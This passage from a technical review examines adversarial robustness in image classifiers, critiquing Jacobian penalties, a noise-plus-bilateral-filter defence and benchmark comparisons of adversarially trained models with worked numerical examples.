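The experiments tested networks with one hidden layer on XOR and MNIST, using an attack that relies on queries instead of gradients, so gradient masking was less of a concern. On both tasks, penalising every layer except the readout gave larger average perturbations than penalising every layer. The MNIST network's features also remained more robust after its readout was replaced with a newly trained one, with no loss of accuracy compared with the unpenalised network.

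These results may not carry over to deep networks. With one hidden layer, the penalty applies to a single matrix, whereas Roth and colleagues' similar penalty on every layer of a seven-layer network hardly helped. Rescaling the weights can also reduce the penalty without changing any of the network's decisions. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, dividing the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the readout weights by 10 makes the penalty 100 times smaller. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the readout can undo such a rescaling.

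Jakubovitz and Giryes had generally found less robustness when they penalised the Jacobian of earlier layers instead of that of the logits. The two findings are compatible, since their readout was already in place and a penalty on the logits could reflect its weights.

### Filters and noise

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds random noise to each image and then smooths it with a bilateral filter. This filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are close and similar in brightness, so it smooths faint texture but preserves strong edges.

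Their theory describes an ideal filter $\varphi$ that leaves clean images alone and shrinks any deviation from them. For a small perturbation $a$,

$$\varphi(x+a)\approx x+J_\varphi a.$$

To deliver $a$ to the network, the attacker has to add $J_\varphi^{-1}a$ to the image. If $a$ lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5, the added perturbation is twice as long as $a$. If the eigenvalue is zero, nothing the attacker adds along that direction reaches the network.

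But a filter with a zero eigenvalue doesn't necessarily stop the attack, because the attacker can choose a perturbation in a direction the filter doesn't block. Suppose the margin is 1 and its gradient is $(0.6,0.8)$, so the smallest perturbation that changes the decision has length 1. A filter with eigenvalue 1 along the first axis and 0 along the second blocks most of that perturbation. The gradient through the filter is $(0.6,0)$, so a perturbation of length 1.67 along the first axis still changes the decision.

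Stalder and colleagues also use the eigenvalues to limit how much longer the attack must become, which is generally valid only if $J_\varphi$ is symmetric. Take

$$J_\varphi=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.7\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are about 0.96 and 0.26, so perturbations must grow by a factor of 1.04 to 3.8, depending on their direction. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, which would incorrectly give a factor of 2 in every direction. A bilateral filter's Jacobian is generally not symmetric, because each pixel's average has its own weights.

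The small-step assumption is especially doubtful for a filter that preserves edges. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equally bright, and the filter gives each pixel's neighbour a third of the weight it gives the pixel itself. The filter halves a tiny difference introduced between them, so the eigenvalue for that direction is 0.5. As the difference grows, the filter preserves more of it, as it does with an edge. At twice the filter's brightness scale (the $\sigma$ of its Gaussian weighting), 91 per cent of the difference survives. An attacker who needs a difference of that size can therefore use a perturbation only slightly longer than the one that would work without the filter.

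Another gap is that a filter assumed to leave every clean image unchanged can't shrink every deviation. If two nearby images are both clean, the filter must preserve the difference between them.

Stalder and colleagues argue that random noise protects against perturbations that get past the filter. They imagine the perturbed images that fool the network as a region of fixed volume. If the region is a thin filament reaching close to the original image, a perturbed image in it gets past the filter, but noise easily knocks it out of the region. A perturbed image in a thick ball farther away survives the noise, but the filter pulls it back out. Their formula treats the length of the noise as a single Gaussian variable, but in thousands of dimensions the length of Gaussian noise is nearly constant. For a ball centred on the perturbed image, with a radius half that length, the formula gives a 38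 per cent chance of staying inside, when the true chance is practically zero.

They trained EfficientNet-B0 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without each component. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under three of their attacks. The EoT attack averages gradients over many random draws so that the noise doesn't hide the best direction.

| Preprocessing | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ attack | EoT attack | $\ell_2$ attack |
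|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |

The filter alone hardly helped against the $\ell_\infty$ attack, but adding it to the noise raised accuracy by 11 points. Stalder and colleagues take such results as support for their account of filaments and balls, but measuring accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit can produce the same pattern even if that account is wrong. Suppose a perturbation of 2 grey levels is needed to fool the network on every image, the filter doubles this and the noise triples it. At a limit of 8, accuracy is zero with either defence alone (4 and 6 levels) and 100 per cent with both (12 levels). On a ten-class set of ImageNet photographs, where the undefended network was more accurate under attack, the combination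 did about as well as noise alone.

Much of the apparent robustness also depended on the attack. With both components, accuracy was 36.5 per cent under the ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attack but only 18.9 per cent under EoT. For larger, adversarially trained networks, Stalder and colleagues designed an attack that computes its perturbations without the noise. The preprocessing still helped against this attack, but its extra advantage at large perturbation sizes disappeared. They attribute that extra advantage to gradient masking by the filter.

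### How robust are the best networks?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published up to 2024, with ordinary networks. The adversarially trained models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack. The table shows how much clean accuracy these models lose on average, in percentage points, compared first with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and then with the best ordinary network.

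| Dataset and limit | Clean | Under attack | Cost, similar network | Cost, best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8 grey levels classifies 93.6 per cent of clean images correctly and 75.3 per cent under attack. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary network, but this gap reflects differences in architecture and training data as well as robustness. The comparison with similar networks is fairer, although Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture for about half of the models.

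Stalder and colleagues claim a small improvement on the best earlier model without postprocessing, which reached 73.7 per cent. Their largest network, which combines adversarial training with noise and filtering, reached 74.3 per cent under standard AutoAttack. Under the stronger version, which averages over the noise, it reached 73.0 per cent, below the earlier model. The reduction in training is more convincing, as their network used 50 million artificial images instead of 500 million and about 35 per cent of the earlier model's computation.

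### Does larger also mean more visible?

For an average CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, the perturbation lengths that Jakubovitz and Giryes measured correspond to about 1.5 grey levels per value for the ordinary network and about 7.7 for the network trained with both the Jacobian penalty and adversarial training. A fivefold increase would make the same pattern much easier to see, but training can also change which pattern works best.

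A penalty could therefore make perturbations larger without making them more visible. In the earlier example of an attacker with two directions, the network's gains were 10 and 5 and the person's sensitivities were 4 and 1, so the least visible perturbation used the second direction. The squared Frobenius norm is $100+25$, so the penalty falls mostly on the first direction. If training halves the first gain to 5, the shortest perturbation doubles in length, but the attacker can still produce the same human response by using the second direction.

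Training could instead penalise $\mathrm{tr}(JH^{-1}J^\top)$, where $H$ is the person's sensitivity matrix from that example. The two directions would then contribute $100/16 = 6.25$ and $25$, so most of the penalty would fall on the less visible direction. This again requires a good model of human vision.

Evidence from the gradients of robust networks suggests that training often changes the pattern of perturbations in a helpful way. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) review this work in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. Tsipras and colleagues found that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with features that people consider important. Etmann and colleagues proved that limiting the gain of a linear model makes its gradients align with the input images.

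A short calculation shows why distance and alignment go together. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the logits equal $J(x)x$, so a margin with gradient $w$ equals $w^\top x$. The linear distance to the boundary is therefore

$$\frac{w^\top x}{\|w\|}=\|x\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the image. For an image of fixed length, a larger distance means a better aligned gradient. The alignment can still be slight. Applied to the CIFAR-10 lengths above, the formula gives angles of about 89.3 degrees for the ordinary network and 86.5 degrees for the most robust one. Real networks have bias terms, so these angles are only rough, but a gradient can evidently become much better aligned and still look little like the image.

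Noack and colleagues tested the reverse relation by training networks to have readable gradients. They added loss terms that rewarded a new network for matching the direction of an adversarially trained network's gradients and for keeping its own gradients small. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this improved robustness more than a Jacobian penalty did. Averaging the target gradients over noisy copies of each image improved robustness further, especially against large perturbations.

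Noack and colleagues conclude that readable gradients are a crucial factor in robustness. I find this plausible but not established, since the target gradients also carry information about which features a robust network uses. Smoothing could also help for a different reason, by teaching the new network to keep its gradient steady around each image. Noack and colleagues say the method is not meant as a practical defence, because it needs a robust network to begin with.

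A readable gradient does not show that a successful attack changes what people see in the image. The experiments with principal distortions are suggestive, but they included no human thresholds. A 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Stalder and colleagues cite it for the claim that people classify only about 90 per cent of attacked images correctly, so some attacks may change or obscure the object itself.

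That can explain only part of the remaining failures. The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about 25 per cent of attacked images. If people misclassify 10 per cent of the same images, at least 15 per cent must fool the network while people recognise the object. The estimate is rough because the images in the human study may have come from attacks on other networks. Recognition also does not fully measure visibility, since people may notice that an image looks altered even when they can name the object.
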